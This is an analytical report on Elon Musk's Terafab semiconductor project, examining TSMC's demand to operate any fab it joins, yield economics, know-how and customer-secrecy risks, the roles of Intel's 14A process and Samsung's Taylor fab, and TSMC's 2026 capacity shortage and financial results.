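On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 16 April, a JPMorgan analyst asked Wei about Terafab and about winning back a customer that had also signed with Samsung. Wei replied that there were "no shortcuts". He said a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, and that a foundry needs technology leadership, manufacturing excellence, customer trust and good service. The analyst then asked whether TSMC was losing customers because it lacked capacity. Wei repeated how long a fab takes to build and agreed that capacity was very tight, but did not clearly deny losing customers.

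Those times add up to three to five years. Terafab launched in March 2026, so on that schedule it would reach its planned output between 2029 and 2031. Wei has an obvious interest in making a newcomer's task sound hard, but TSMC's record fits his range. Its first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production at the end of 2024.

In July a Morgan Stanley analyst asked about competition from Samsung, which was earning huge profits from memory chips, and Intel, which had the American government's support. Wei said that money and government help were welcome, but that technology, manufacturing and customer trust had mattered most throughout his thirty or forty years in the industry. Borrowing a customer's line, he said that choosing a process and ramping it up was "not buying milk from 7-Eleven". According to TSMC's transcript, he said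 a customer has to understand the technology, try it out with test chips, and then work with the foundry to prepare the capacity and ramp it up, which takes about five years.

Neither answer was about who should run Terafab. But Musk's companies can supply money, land, a building and standard tools, which Wei thinks are the easier parts. If TSMC let other people run a fab with its process, the fab would lack TSMC's manufacturing skill, which he considers just as important.

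### How the operator affects yield

The settings for the many steps of a leading-edge process depend on one another. If a film comes out slightly too thick, the next machine has to etch for longer, which changes the shape of the wire that the following layer must meet. Small errors also add up. If a process had 1,000 steps and each went right 99.9% of the time, only 37% of chips would get through undamaged, compared with about 90% if each step went right 99.99% of the time.

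Engineers often estimate yield with a simple formula:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the yield, A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit area. The formula assumes that defects land on the wafer at random. A chip then has A × D of them on average, and the exponential gives the chance that it has none.

The table applies it to a 6 cm² chip, about the size of a large AI processor, and a 1 cm² chip, closer to a phone processor. It assumes a wafer costs $20,000 to process and holds 90 of the large chips. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any company's process.

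| Defects per cm² | Yield of 6 cm² chip | Working 6 cm² chips per wafer | Cost of each | Yield of 1 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 49 | $400 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 27 | $740 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 4 or 5 | $4,500 | 61% |

A fab with 0.5 defects per cm² could still make money from small chips, but it would be nearly useless for large ones. Musk wants very large chips for his data centres, so his plan depends heavily on low defect density.

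D is also the sum of the defects each step adds. If one faulty machine adds 0.1 defects per cm² to a line that had 0.1 before, the yield of the large chip falls from 55% to 30%, even though every other machine works as well as before. The staff have to notice the drop, work out which step caused it and fix it while wafers keep arriving.

The formula leaves out several things that affect yield. Real defects tend to cluster, so several may fall on the same chip, and yields are higher than the formula predicts. Some chips with defects can still be sold because they have spare circuits or because the faulty parts can be switched off. Other chips have no defects but run too slowly or use too much power. The formula also treats D as fixed, but in a new fab it falls as staff find and remove the causes of defects. The formula shows how much defect density matters, but it doesn't show that only TSMC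 can lower it.

TSMC's advantage comes partly from experience and partly from volume. If a fault ruins one wafer in 1,000, a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month will give its engineers about 100 examples to study each month, while one that makes 3,000 will give them about three. Terafab's trial output is expected to be 3,000 wafers a month in 2029, according to Wccftech's *Elon Musk Tells TSMC's CEO That Terafab Wouldn't Exist if the Foundry Could Keep Up With His Chip Demand*. TSMC can also apply a fix from one fab in all the others that run the same process.

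This only works if the fabs are alike, so chipmakers copy a proven line as closely as they can. Intel calls its version "Copy Exactly!". In April Wei said that TSMC reserves land in Taiwan for its newest node because the ramp needs "tight integration with R&D operations". Fabs elsewhere reproduce the process after the engineers in Taiwan have found most of the problems.

TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that this depends on people as well as documents. In 2023 it postponed production at its first fab there by a year, blamed a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who led the company's American business, said the fab's yield was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Having the same process and similar tools did not keep the project on schedule, but the process worked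 well once trained people had set it up. TrendForce points out that the United States lags behind Asia in chip engineers and fab-building experience, so Terafab would face the same shortage.

Musk's plan to modify the tools would undermine the copying. A machine that his engineers had rebuilt to run faster would no longer behave like its counterparts in Taiwan, so TSMC's records of settings and faults would be a poorer guide to it. TSMC would have to test the changed process again, and customers might have to requalify their chips. Musk also boasted that he would be able to enjoy burgers and cigars in his fab, because wafers could stay sealed off from the air around them. Tom's Hardware joked that TSMC's management would rule out "burgers and cigars in the cleanroom". Modern fabs already move wafers in closed pods, but few experienced operators would want to test Musk's idea on a customer's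 order.

The engineering argument has limits, because one company can successfully run another's process. GlobalFoundries licensed Samsung's 14 nm process in 2014 and went on to make AMD's processors with it in New York State. But GlobalFoundries was already a foundry with thousands of trained staff, and it set out to copy Samsung's process, not to improve on the machines. The example supports letting Musk's companies run a fab if they become competent, but offers little support for letting them run their first.

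### What a customer could learn on the production floor

The worry about know-how that 박 reports comes from the industry, not from Wei. To speed up an etching machine on a line that TSMC ran, Musk's engineers would need to know its current settings, what the wafers look like before and after etching, and how each change affects the yield. A competitor would want much the same information. If the engineers did this at every bottleneck, they would learn how TSMC handles the hardest parts of its process. Intel's place in Terafab adds to the risk, because an engineer could apply those lessons on a neighbouring line that used Intel's process, without taking any documents.

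Taiwan's chip industry began with this kind of learning. In 1976 the American company RCA licensed a chipmaking process to a government laboratory in Taiwan and trained its engineers. Their pilot plant soon got better yields than RCA did, and TSMC grew out of that laboratory in 1987. The parallel is loose, because RCA sold the licence willingly and its process was already old, but TSMC's managers already understand the danger.

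TSMC worries about leaks, whatever Wei's reasons were in October. In November 2025 it sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice president who had joined Intel, because it thought he would probably pass on trade secrets. Intel rejected the allegation.

Still, the danger is distant. A veteran analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expected the project to take five to ten years and to have no effect on TSMC in the short to medium term. TSMC plans to start volume production of A14, the node after N2, in 2028, so much of what a visitor learned about N2 would be out of date by the time Terafab could compete. But methods of finding and removing defects remain useful from one node to the next, and TSMC would probably be most reluctant to teach those.

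Even if TSMC ran the fab, Terafab could still learn TSMC's methods in other ways. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reports that Terafab plans to hire engineers from Taiwan, according to Zuhair in *Elon Musk's Terafab quest has begun as Tesla poaches Taiwanese engineers*. Former TSMC staff would bring much experience even if they kept every legally protected secret. But the operating condition would prevent the quickest and most complete way of learning, which is to work on a live TSMC line and see its yield data every day.

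### Other customers' designs

A foundry also has to protect its customers' information. The masks contain a chip's whole layout, and the production schedule shows how many chips a customer has ordered and roughly when it can sell them. Test results show what share of the chips work.

Many of TSMC's customers supply Musk, compete with him in chip design or cloud computing, or both. Nvidia or Google would be unlikely to send wafers to a line where Musk's employees ran the machines and could see the data. Nenni (2026), in *TSMC to Elon Musk*, a commentary on the chip industry site SemiWiki, quotes TSMC's stated mission of being "the trusted technology and capacity provider" for the makers of logic chips. If customers stopped trusting TSMC with their designs, it would lose far more than it could gain from one fab in Texas.

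This matters only if TSMC would make other customers' chips there. If it made only Musk's, the case for TSMC running the fab would rest on yield and know-how. Even with TSMC in charge, some customers might dislike having their chips made in a building Musk owned, where he controlled the power, the water and access to the site.

### Whether TSMC is using its bargaining power

The day after the call, Chen (2026) offered a different interpretation in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, an article in the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES. Supply chain sources told her that TSMC was more and more openly asserting the bargaining power it gets from its scale and its lead in process technology. The sources are unnamed, and suppliers who negotiate with TSMC may be quick to see its statements this way. But the interpretation is plausible because TSMC could do without a deal more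 easily than Musk could. Its leading-edge fabs were full and it could build more of its own, while Musk would lose the most experienced manufacturer on the market.

By late November TSMC had made that alternative more concrete. Downing (2026) reported in *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* that the company had filed plans for its own fab campus in Brazos County, next to the county where Musk plans to build Terafab. A plant that opens in 2031 cannot replace capacity in 2028 or 2029, but it gives TSMC a way into Texas without accepting Musk's terms.

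Some evidence suggests that Musk was giving way. On 3 November 凤凰网 relayed a DIGITIMES report, again based on supply chain sources, that he was reassessing the project and might reopen negotiations with TSMC. According to the report, TSMC might take the main responsibility for building and running the fab, and the talks might also cover joint investment and advanced packaging. The shareholdings and the division of work were unsettled. If the report is right, Wei's firmness had an effect within three weeks, but neither company has confirmed it.

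Wei's October remark about not leaving food on the table is weaker evidence that TSMC would bargain hard than it may seem. In 张's transcript, it comes at the end of his prepared remarks about making more 3 nm chips. He had used almost the same phrase about packaging in April. The remark explains why TSMC would consider Terafab at all. If anything, it weakens TSMC's position, because wanting every order gives TSMC a reason to compromise.

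TSMC may have good engineering reasons for its demand as well as the power to enforce it. Bargaining power explains why Wei could state the condition so bluntly and in public, but not why he chose it over a majority stake, a high price or a guaranteed volume. He left ownership open. TSMC's preference for running the fabs it invests in also predates the AI boom. In the 1990s, it ran a joint-venture fab in Washington State with three of its customers, when it had much less power over them.

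### Whether the condition protects TSMC's market power

A critic could accept the engineering argument and still object that TSMC's condition would stop a possible competitor from emerging. TSMC dominates the foundry business, and its customers want alternatives. Musk is one of the few people with the money and the motive to create one. If TSMC will help only when its own staff run the fab, Musk's companies will pay for the building but won't learn how to run the next fab themselves. Terafab would then add to TSMC's capacity, in a building that Musk's companies own.

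Musk told Wei that Terafab would not exist if TSMC could keep up with his demand for chips, according to the headline of Wccftech's April article. From his side, it looks unfair for TSMC to fall short of that demand and also refuse to let him learn how to make the chips.

TSMC's finances lend some support to the objection. Its gross margin rose from 62.3% in the last quarter of 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, well above its long-term target of 56% or more. Nenni, an open admirer of the company, writes that N3 has "ZERO competition" among foundries and hopes that Intel and Samsung will offer real alternatives at 2 nm. *TSMC's pricing power stays intact as AI demand keeps fabs full* (Chen, June 2026) describes market talk that prices for advanced chips and packaging would rise again in late 2026 and in 2027. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, did not rule out moderate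 increases and pointed to inflation and the cost of building fabs abroad.

Wei's answer on prices is that TSMC holds back. In July he said it did not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive that, and that it aimed to earn enough to keep expanding. He joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. TSMC could probably charge more during such a shortage, and it keeps that power even if it chooses to use it gently. Wei has also been inconsistent about how much competitors matter to him. In April he said that TSMC planned its capacity in response to customers' demand, not competitors, but in July he said that competition was "number one" among the things it considered.

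The better reply is that TSMC's condition that it run the fab applies only to fabs it joins. Musk can still build Terafab with Intel, buy from Samsung or hire his own experts, and TSMC has no general duty to train a competitor. Samsung has a far smaller market share than TSMC, but it also offered Tesla capacity in its own plant instead of help with Terafab, according to the Bloomberg report that TrendForce summarised. That makes it less likely that TSMC's condition comes only from its dominance.

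Wei has also welcomed competition in packaging. When an analyst asked in July about Intel's packaging technology, he said TSMC's own packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and that he hoped the alternative would succeed. TSMC would benefit, because more packaging from other companies lets it sell more wafers, which bring in most of its revenue. His answer shows that TSMC will let others do part of the work when that suits it, but is much more protective of wafer manufacturing.

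At the leading edge, the risks to yield and secrecy are probably enough to explain TSMC's condition without any wish to hold Musk back, though the condition would also help preserve TSMC's dominance. TSMC's willingness to let Musk's staff run an older process under licence would help distinguish the two explanations, because far fewer secrets would be at risk. TSMC has already licensed older processes for a fab in Singapore that Vanguard, a smaller Taiwanese foundry, is building with the Dutch chipmaker NXP. If it refused Musk similar terms, the argument that it is protecting its market power would look a good deal stronger. But Musk has shown no interest in older chips, so TSMC may never face that choice.

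## Where Intel and Samsung stand

If Musk cannot reach a deal with TSMC, he can turn to Intel or Samsung. Intel joined Terafab on 7 April 2026, and Musk said on Tesla's 22 April earnings call that the plant would use Intel's 14A process. Samsung has a contract to make Tesla's chips at its own fab in Taylor, Texas, which is close to volume production. Neither company is a full substitute for TSMC yet, because Intel doesn't plan to make 14A chips in volume before 2028 and Samsung's contract covers only a small part of what Musk wants.

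### Intel's 14A process

14A stands for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres, though like other node names it is only a label. The process will succeed 18A, Intel's 2 nm-class process for its newest laptop and server processors. Most chips carry power and signals in wires stacked above the transistors, where the two compete for space. 18A moves the power wires to the back of the wafer, and 14A will connect them to the transistors more directly. Intel said in 2025 that 14A chips would perform 15–20% better per watt than 18A chips. Intel also plans to print some layers with ASML's next generation of EUV machines.

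To design a chip for a new process, engineers need its process design kit, a set of files that give their software data on how the transistors behave and which shapes the fab can print. Customers can make early test designs with version 0.5 and start laying out real products with version 0.9, which is nearly final. Intel released version 0.9 for 14A on schedule in October 2026, according to *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026).

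In its *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) for the second quarter, Intel says it expects to begin risk production of its own 14A chips in the second half of 2027 and has committed to high-volume ramps in 2028. In risk production, a chipmaker runs wafers before it has finished qualifying the process, when many chips may still fail.

Musk wants Terafab to start volume production in 2028 too. In April he said only that 14A would "be probably fairly mature or ready for prime time" by the time Terafab scaled up. On his schedule, Terafab would copy a line that Intel was still debugging. A delay of a year or two would make the process safer to copy.

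Intel says 14A has fewer defects and better transistors than 18A had at the same stage. It gives no figures, and improving on 18A doesn't show that 14A will match TSMC's A14, which is due in the same year. But Intel is now much less likely to cancel 14A, the process Musk has chosen. In July 2025 it warned investors that it might pause or abandon 14A if it found no significant outside customer. A year later it had committed to volume production, partly for its own products.

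Outside customers have been slower to appear. Blackwood notes that Intel named no new outside customer for high-volume 14A production in its third-quarter release, and *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the work on external customer programmes as unfinished. Terafab appears to be the largest outside project publicly tied to 14A. But in October it was too early to call the lack of named customers a failure. Tan had told investors in April to expect early design commitments between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027, and chip designers often keep such commitments secret.

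Intel's foundry business still mostly serves Intel. Outside customers paid $293 million, or about 5%, of its $5.8 billion in second-quarter revenue. Revenue rose to $6.7 billion in the third quarter, a figure that again includes sales to other parts of Intel, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). The foundry's operating loss shrank from $2.4 billion in the first quarter to $1.9 billion in the third. Intel is getting better at manufacturing, but it has much less experience than TSMC in making chips designed by other companies.

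### What Intel has agreed to do

In Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) for the first quarter, Tan said he was excited to explore ways to "refactor" process technology with Musk's companies and to look for unconventional ways to make factories more efficient. TSMC's operating condition would probably rule out such experiments. Intel has less to lose from them because it has few outside foundry customers and needs more volume to help pay for 14A.

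The agreement left major terms open as of May, when SpaceX filed a registration statement for its share offering. In the filing, SpaceX described Terafab as in its "very early stages". SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework and would negotiate specific projects separately. SpaceX expected Intel to contribute expertise in designing, making and packaging chips, but the parties had not settled the financial terms or the intellectual property rights. Neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in the project.

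Lawyers write these documents to warn investors about everything that could go wrong, so the statement that a partner may leave isn't as alarming as it sounds. The missing terms are more serious, because Musk's case for running the fab depends heavily on improving the process. If his engineers found a faster way to run one of Intel's steps, the contract would have to specify whether Intel could use it in its own fabs and whether Terafab could use it on another company's process. It would also have to specify whether Terafab could sell 14A chips to other companies, in competition with Intel.

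Tan said in October that Intel would continue the work. On 7 October, the day of Musk's "build and run" remarks, *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Intel had reaffirmed the 14A deal. *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026), a short Hungarian report, adds that Terafab would license 14A from Intel and that Musk's team would build and operate the plant. It says TSMC would license nothing but could help to build and maintain the plant and rent capacity in return. The report's account of Intel's role fits what Musk had already said, but its account of TSMC's role is harder to believe because a week later Wei asked to run a fab, which is much more than helping with one.

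Neither company appears to have announced that it has settled the terms left open in May. Tan's statement shows that Intel still wants to take part, but not whether it has a signed contract or only a loose framework.

Intel also has other demands on its engineers and money. When it reported its third-quarter results on 29 October, Tan said its "immediate priority" was to make more of its own Xeon server processors (Martin, 2026, *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*). Intel raised $23 billion by selling shares, and in July it said it would spend more than $20 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and significantly more in 2027. It was "aggressively locking in" orders for tools, many of them from the same suppliers that Terafab needs. Intel did not mention Terafab in its prepared remarks that month, which mostly concerned the next few quarters. The omission doesn't show that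 Intel had lost interest, but it suggests that Terafab was not yet a significant part of its business.

### Samsung's contract and the Taylor fab

In July 2025, Samsung and Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips from Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, that runs through 2033. Musk called that sum a bare minimum and said the real output would probably be several times higher. At an illustrative price of $20,000 per wafer, $16.5 billion buys 825,000 wafers. Spread over the seven years from 2027 to 2033, that is a little under 10,000 wafers a month. Musk wants about ten times as many from Terafab's first large fab, so even several times the contracted output would leave him well short.

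Musk also said that Samsung had agreed to let Tesla help make the production line more efficient, and that he would "walk the line personally". This is the closest an established foundry has come to giving him what he wants at Terafab. Samsung agreed when its Taylor fab was nearly finished and had no large customer, whereas TSMC's leading-edge fabs are full. But Samsung still owns and runs Taylor, and neither company has said how much of the process Tesla's engineers can see or change, so Tesla may do little more than advise.

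Samsung's Taylor fab advanced quickly in 2026. The company held a ceremony in April to mark the arrival of equipment. In July James Kim, an engineer at Samsung's foundry business, wrote on LinkedIn that Samsung's version of Tesla's AI5 chip had reached tape-out, when designers send the finished layout for mask-making. He deleted the post after the press noticed it (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*).

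Samsung had started trial production of Tesla's AI5 chip on its 2 nm process by mid-September, earlier than the planned start in about November, according to 金融界's *三星美国泰勒工厂提前试产特斯拉AI5芯片* (2026). Samsung aimed to finish validating the process for mass production by the end of the year and to supply Tesla from 2027. Farooqui (2026) also reported the early start in *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*.

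In November, however, Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) gave a later start date and named the next chip, AI6, as the product. Samsung may have run some early AI5 wafers on part of the line in September and planned a trial of the whole plant for December, or the September reports may have been too optimistic. Both accounts put mass production in 2027, so the difference matters little for Terafab. The yield, which Samsung has not published, matters more.

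According to 박, Bloomberg reported in April that the Terafab team had asked Samsung for help. Samsung had good reason to prefer its counter-offer of capacity at Taylor, which would keep its engineers on its own line. 金融界 reports that Samsung's most advanced foundry lines in South Korea were full by September and that it planned to start building a second fab at Taylor by the end of 2026. Industry observers expect that fab to open in 2030, possibly with a 1.4 nm process. Samsung could therefore offer Musk a process in the same class as Intel's 14A, but probably two years later and without letting him run it.

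### Which company makes which Tesla chip

Samsung makes AI4, the chip in Tesla's current cars. Musk said in July 2025 that TSMC would make AI5 and Samsung would make AI6, but he later split AI5 production between the two companies.

| Tesla chip | Manufacturer | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI4 | Samsung | Volume production |
| AI5 | Samsung at Taylor, and TSMC | Volume production expected in mid-2027 |
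| AI6 | Samsung at Taylor | Planned as the successor to AI5 |

Musk gave the mid-2027 date for AI5 on Tesla's second-quarter call, according to *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감* (황, 2026). On the same call, Tesla's head of supply chain said the company would use Samsung's fab for much of its upcoming work.

Samsung therefore has a larger share of Tesla's own chip designs than TSMC does, but Musk depends on TSMC more than this suggests, because his companies' data centres run mostly on Nvidia processors, which TSMC makes. Even if Samsung supplied every chip for Tesla's cars and robots, Musk would still need TSMC for the computers that train his AI models.

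Splitting AI5 also shows how using a second manufacturer adds engineering work. Samsung and TSMC have different design rules, so Tesla needed two physical versions of the chip that would run the same software. Samsung's version reached tape-out several months after TSMC's, according to *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026). Tesla accepted the extra work in return for more capacity and some protection if either foundry ran into trouble.

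### Why Musk might want TSMC as well as Intel

By early October, less than six months after choosing Intel's 14A process, Musk was talking to TSMC. He may want a second process alongside 14A, just as he has two manufacturers for AI5. Or he may doubt that 14A will be good enough or ready in time.

Musk's past behaviour supports the idea of a second process. The reported request to Samsung came to light in the same month Intel joined, so his team was probably looking for other partners before Intel had time to disappoint him. Since then, Intel has delivered the 14A design kit on time and committed to volume production. Nothing Intel announced between April and October would obviously have shaken his confidence.

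One reason to doubt Intel's position is that it has not yet run 14A in volume or named a large outside customer for it. TSMC's 2 nm process is already ramping, which would appeal to anyone who needed chips in 2028. DIGITIMES also reported in early November that Musk might let TSMC take the main responsibility for building and running the fab, a larger role than that of a second supplier.

But if that report is right, it could equally mean that Musk had begun to doubt his own companies. A licence from Intel would give him a process, but his staff would still have to make it work, whereas TSMC would bring people who have done this many times. TSMC's need for capacity may also have prompted the talks, in which case they are weak evidence of what Musk thinks of Intel.

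A second process seems the slightly more likely explanation, but Musk may not have decided. Talking to TSMC has little downside for him, and it strengthens his position with Intel while the licence terms remain open.

A signed Intel licence that sets a price and settles intellectual property rights would be good evidence that Musk still wants 14A. SpaceX now has public shareholders and would have to disclose such a contract if it were material. A Tesla or SpaceX test chip on 14A in 2027 would be stronger evidence, because it takes months of engineers' time. An order for ASML's newest machines would also point to 14A, since TSMC has no use for them before 2030. The lack of an order would be weaker evidence against 14A, because Intel has said it can also make 14A with the current machines.

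The division of work in any TSMC deal would also help show whether Musk doubts Intel. If he ordered versions of the same chip on both Intel's and TSMC's processes, he would be repeating what he did with AI5. If TSMC took over the first phase and Intel's process moved to a later one, the change would more likely reflect doubt about Intel, especially if Intel kept to its own schedule in the meantime.

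### Whether two processes could share one site

Two foundries' processes could share the Grimes County site, but probably not the same production lines. SpaceX says the plant will cover more than 100 million square feet, so there is room for separate buildings. The buildings could share power, water treatment and gas supplies without either foundry learning much about the other's process.

Intel's 2024 agreement with the Taiwanese foundry UMC is a partial precedent. The two companies agreed to develop a 12 nm process together and use it in Intel's Arizona factories, on the campus where Intel also makes 18A chips. But Intel runs that whole campus, while at Terafab TSMC would be working next to a competitor's process in a complex owned by that competitor's partner.

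Running both processes on the same machines would be much harder. The two processes use different materials and settings, and residue from one can spoil wafers from the other. Engineers would have to clean and retest a machine each time they switched it from one to the other. A process with power wires on the back of the wafer also needs equipment that TSMC's N2 does not, to bond each wafer to a second one, flip it and grind it thin. Each process would therefore need its own tools, including spares for breakdowns.

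Terafab would also have to be large enough to support both processes. At 100,000 wafer starts a month, each could have 50,000, which is plenty for engineers to learn from. At the trial output of 3,000 a month expected in 2029, each would have only 1,500, and both would probably improve more slowly. It would make more sense to start with one process and add the other later.

Intel's packaging would be easier to combine with TSMC's chips. Its newest method, EMIB-T, connects neighbouring chips through small pieces of silicon embedded in the package's base, and the chips can come from different foundries. Intel expects customers to ramp up EMIB-T products in 2027, a year before its 14A process enters volume production. Wei has said he hopes Intel's packaging succeeds, because TSMC's is in short supply. Intel could therefore keep a useful role in Terafab even if TSMC made most of the wafers.

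## Is TSMC short enough of capacity to need Terafab?

TSMC cannot make nearly as many leading-edge chips as its customers want, and it expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026. Musk can mainly offer land, power and a building, which would relieve the shortage only if TSMC lacked them. TSMC has plenty of cash and is already putting up its own buildings at record speed. It seems more limited by machines, experienced staff and packaging, and Terafab would compete with it for machines and staff. TSMC therefore probably doesn't need Terafab to get through the current shortage, though a finished building in Texas could be useful from about 2029 if demand stays high.

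### The third quarter of 2026

TSMC's revenue for July to September was $46.72 billion, up 41.2% on a year earlier, and its net profit was NT$763.06 billion, up 68.7%, according to company figures in 郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. Reuters' *TSMC Q3 profit jumps 69% to record, beating expectations* (2026) reported that the profit was a record and beat market forecasts. Revenue also exceeded the top of TSMC's July guidance, which was $45.8 billion (TSMC, 2026).

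Revenue rose by 50.9% in Taiwan dollars, compared with 41.2% in US dollars, because a US dollar bought about 7% more Taiwan dollars than a year earlier (1.509 ÷ 1.412 ≈ 1.07). The exchange rate also boosted TSMC's profit, since it bills mostly in US dollars and pays many of its costs in Taiwan dollars. The US dollar figure is a better guide to how much the business grew.

Gross margin was 66.4%, down 1.3 percentage points from the second quarter. Huang, the chief financial officer, blamed the 2 nm ramp. Adding back the 3 to 4 points by which he had expected the ramp to lower the margin gives about 70%, so the rest of the business was probably running close to full capacity and selling at good prices.

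The table shows how TSMC's wafer revenue has shifted towards newer nodes.

| Node | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 0% | 3% | 8% |
| 3 nm | 28% | 30% | 33% |
| 5 nm | 35% | 33% | 28% |
| 7 nm | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| Older | 23% | 23% | 21% |

If wafer revenue grew in line with total revenue, 2 nm sales roughly tripled in one quarter, from $1.2 billion to $3.7 billion, while 3 nm sales rose by more than 25% to about $15 billion and 5 nm sales stayed at about $13 billion. TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm tools to make 3 nm chips, so flat 5 nm sales don't necessarily mean weak demand.

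High-performance computing, which includes AI and server processors and networking chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue. Smartphones brought in 21%, cars and connected devices 4% each, and consumer electronics 1%. High-performance computing accounted for about 80% of the increase in dollar revenue since the second quarter. North American customers supply more than 75% of TSMC's revenue, according to 서 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62조원대 신기록...AI 반도체 호황 이어져*. This helps explain why the company is looking for more sites in the United States.

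### Growth of 61% and growth of 44%

In these results, the 61% growth forecast is the top of the range for the fourth quarter alone, and the 44% forecast is for all of 2026.

TSMC expects fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion. Revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $33.73 billion, according to a January release from TSMC (2026).

| Q4 2026 revenue | Divided by $33.73 billion | Growth on a year earlier |
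|---|---|---|
| $52.3 billion (bottom) | 1.55 | 55% |
| $53.3 billion (middle) | 1.58 | 58% |
| $54.3 billion (top) | 1.61 | 61% |

For the full year, the four quarters have to be added up. Second-quarter revenue was $40.20 billion, 12.0% more than in the first, so the first quarter brought in about $35.9 billion. With the middle of the fourth-quarter range, the total is:

35.9 + 40.2 + 46.7 + 53.3 = $176.1 billion

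This is 44% more than TSMC's 2025 revenue of $122.42 billion. Even at the top of the fourth-quarter range, the year's growth would be only about 45%.

The fourth quarter of 2026 looks so strong partly because growth was slow in the same quarter of 2025. Revenue rose by just 1.9% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, while TSMC expects a rise of about 14% between the same quarters of 2026.

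In a third forecast, made in January, TSMC said its revenue from AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, would grow by a percentage in the mid to high 50s each year from 2024 to 2029. When an analyst asked for an update in July, Wei declined to give a number and said only that it was "stronger and stronger and stronger", according to TSMC's transcript.

None of these figures measures the shortage. A company can grow by 44% and still meet all its orders. Revenue also doesn't track the number of wafers. TSMC has historically increased its total capacity by a mid to high single-digit percentage each year (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). If 2026 was similar, most of the revenue growth came from selling more expensive wafers and more packaging.

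### How large the shortage is

On the October call, Wei said that demand was "still far above our capability today to supply", according to ABC News, but he did not say by how much. 박 reports that TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027, because customers keep raising their orders. In 郑's account, Wei was more cautious and said he couldn't judge whether the gap would widen or narrow. Both report that TSMC does not expect to catch up soon.

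Customers' orders are a poor measure of the shortage. When chips are scarce, a buyer has reason to ask for more than it needs in the hope of getting enough. Two cloud companies may also plan for future business that only one of them can win. Wei made this point in July, joking that every customer told him the truth but "all the truth together is not a truth".

TSMC therefore makes its own estimate. In July Wei said the company checked the progress of AI data centres, including their buildings, locations and racks, to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. By October it had sent teams to look at construction and power supply in the United States. It also considers whether the cloud companies can afford their plans. TSMC still found that demand exceeded supply.

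That estimate is better evidence than a large number of orders, but TSMC does not publish it and has an obvious interest in reassuring investors. Its expansion of 3 nm capacity is more convincing. TSMC does not usually add capacity to a node after reaching the planned level, because customers move on to the next node. It is now building several more 3 nm fabs even as 2 nm production ramps up, and it would lose a lot of money if it had misjudged demand.

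The shortage is mostly at 3 nm and 2 nm. In July Wei said demand for many older chips was "not that strong", with exceptions such as power-management chips and image sensors. TSMC has shared some of the work among its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm lines. Advanced packaging was also short, which is why Wei welcomed Intel's alternative in July.

Wei said in October that most of TSMC's large American customers had asked for more capacity, though TSMC doesn't publish a waiting list. In Business Next's *台積電獲利創新高，股價卻遇逆風？* (2026), the technology expert 吳金榮 named some of the companies competing for the newest nodes. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek use 2 nm for their latest phone chips, AMD uses it for its Venice server processor, and Microsoft uses it for the main part of its Maia AI chip. Intel buys 3 nm chips from TSMC for parts of its processors.

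Nvidia's AI processors are only part of the demand. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, also need many ordinary server processors. In July, Wei said TSMC was working with customers to balance its wafer supply between different kinds of chip. Giving more wafers to one kind leaves fewer for the others, so Musk's companies are competing with most of the industry for the same production lines.

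### What TSMC is building

TSMC began 2026 with a capital expenditure budget of $52 billion to $56 billion, raised it to $60 billion to $64 billion in July, and confirmed the higher range in October. About 70% to 80% of the budget goes to advanced processes and 10% to 20% to packaging, testing, mask making and similar work. The first phase of Terafab, at $16.8 billion, would cost about a quarter of TSMC's 2026 budget.

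The budget will probably rise again. Huang said spending from 2026 to 2028 would be significantly higher than in the previous three years but gave no figure for 2027. 张 reports that Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion for that year and UBS forecasts $90 billion, while the average forecast in a Bloomberg survey is $75 billion.

TSMC would welcome Musk's money but can easily afford to expand without it. In the third quarter its operations generated about NT$920 billion in cash, roughly twice the NT$443 billion it spent on buildings and equipment. It ended the quarter with about $126 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover its planned capital spending for 2026 twice over.

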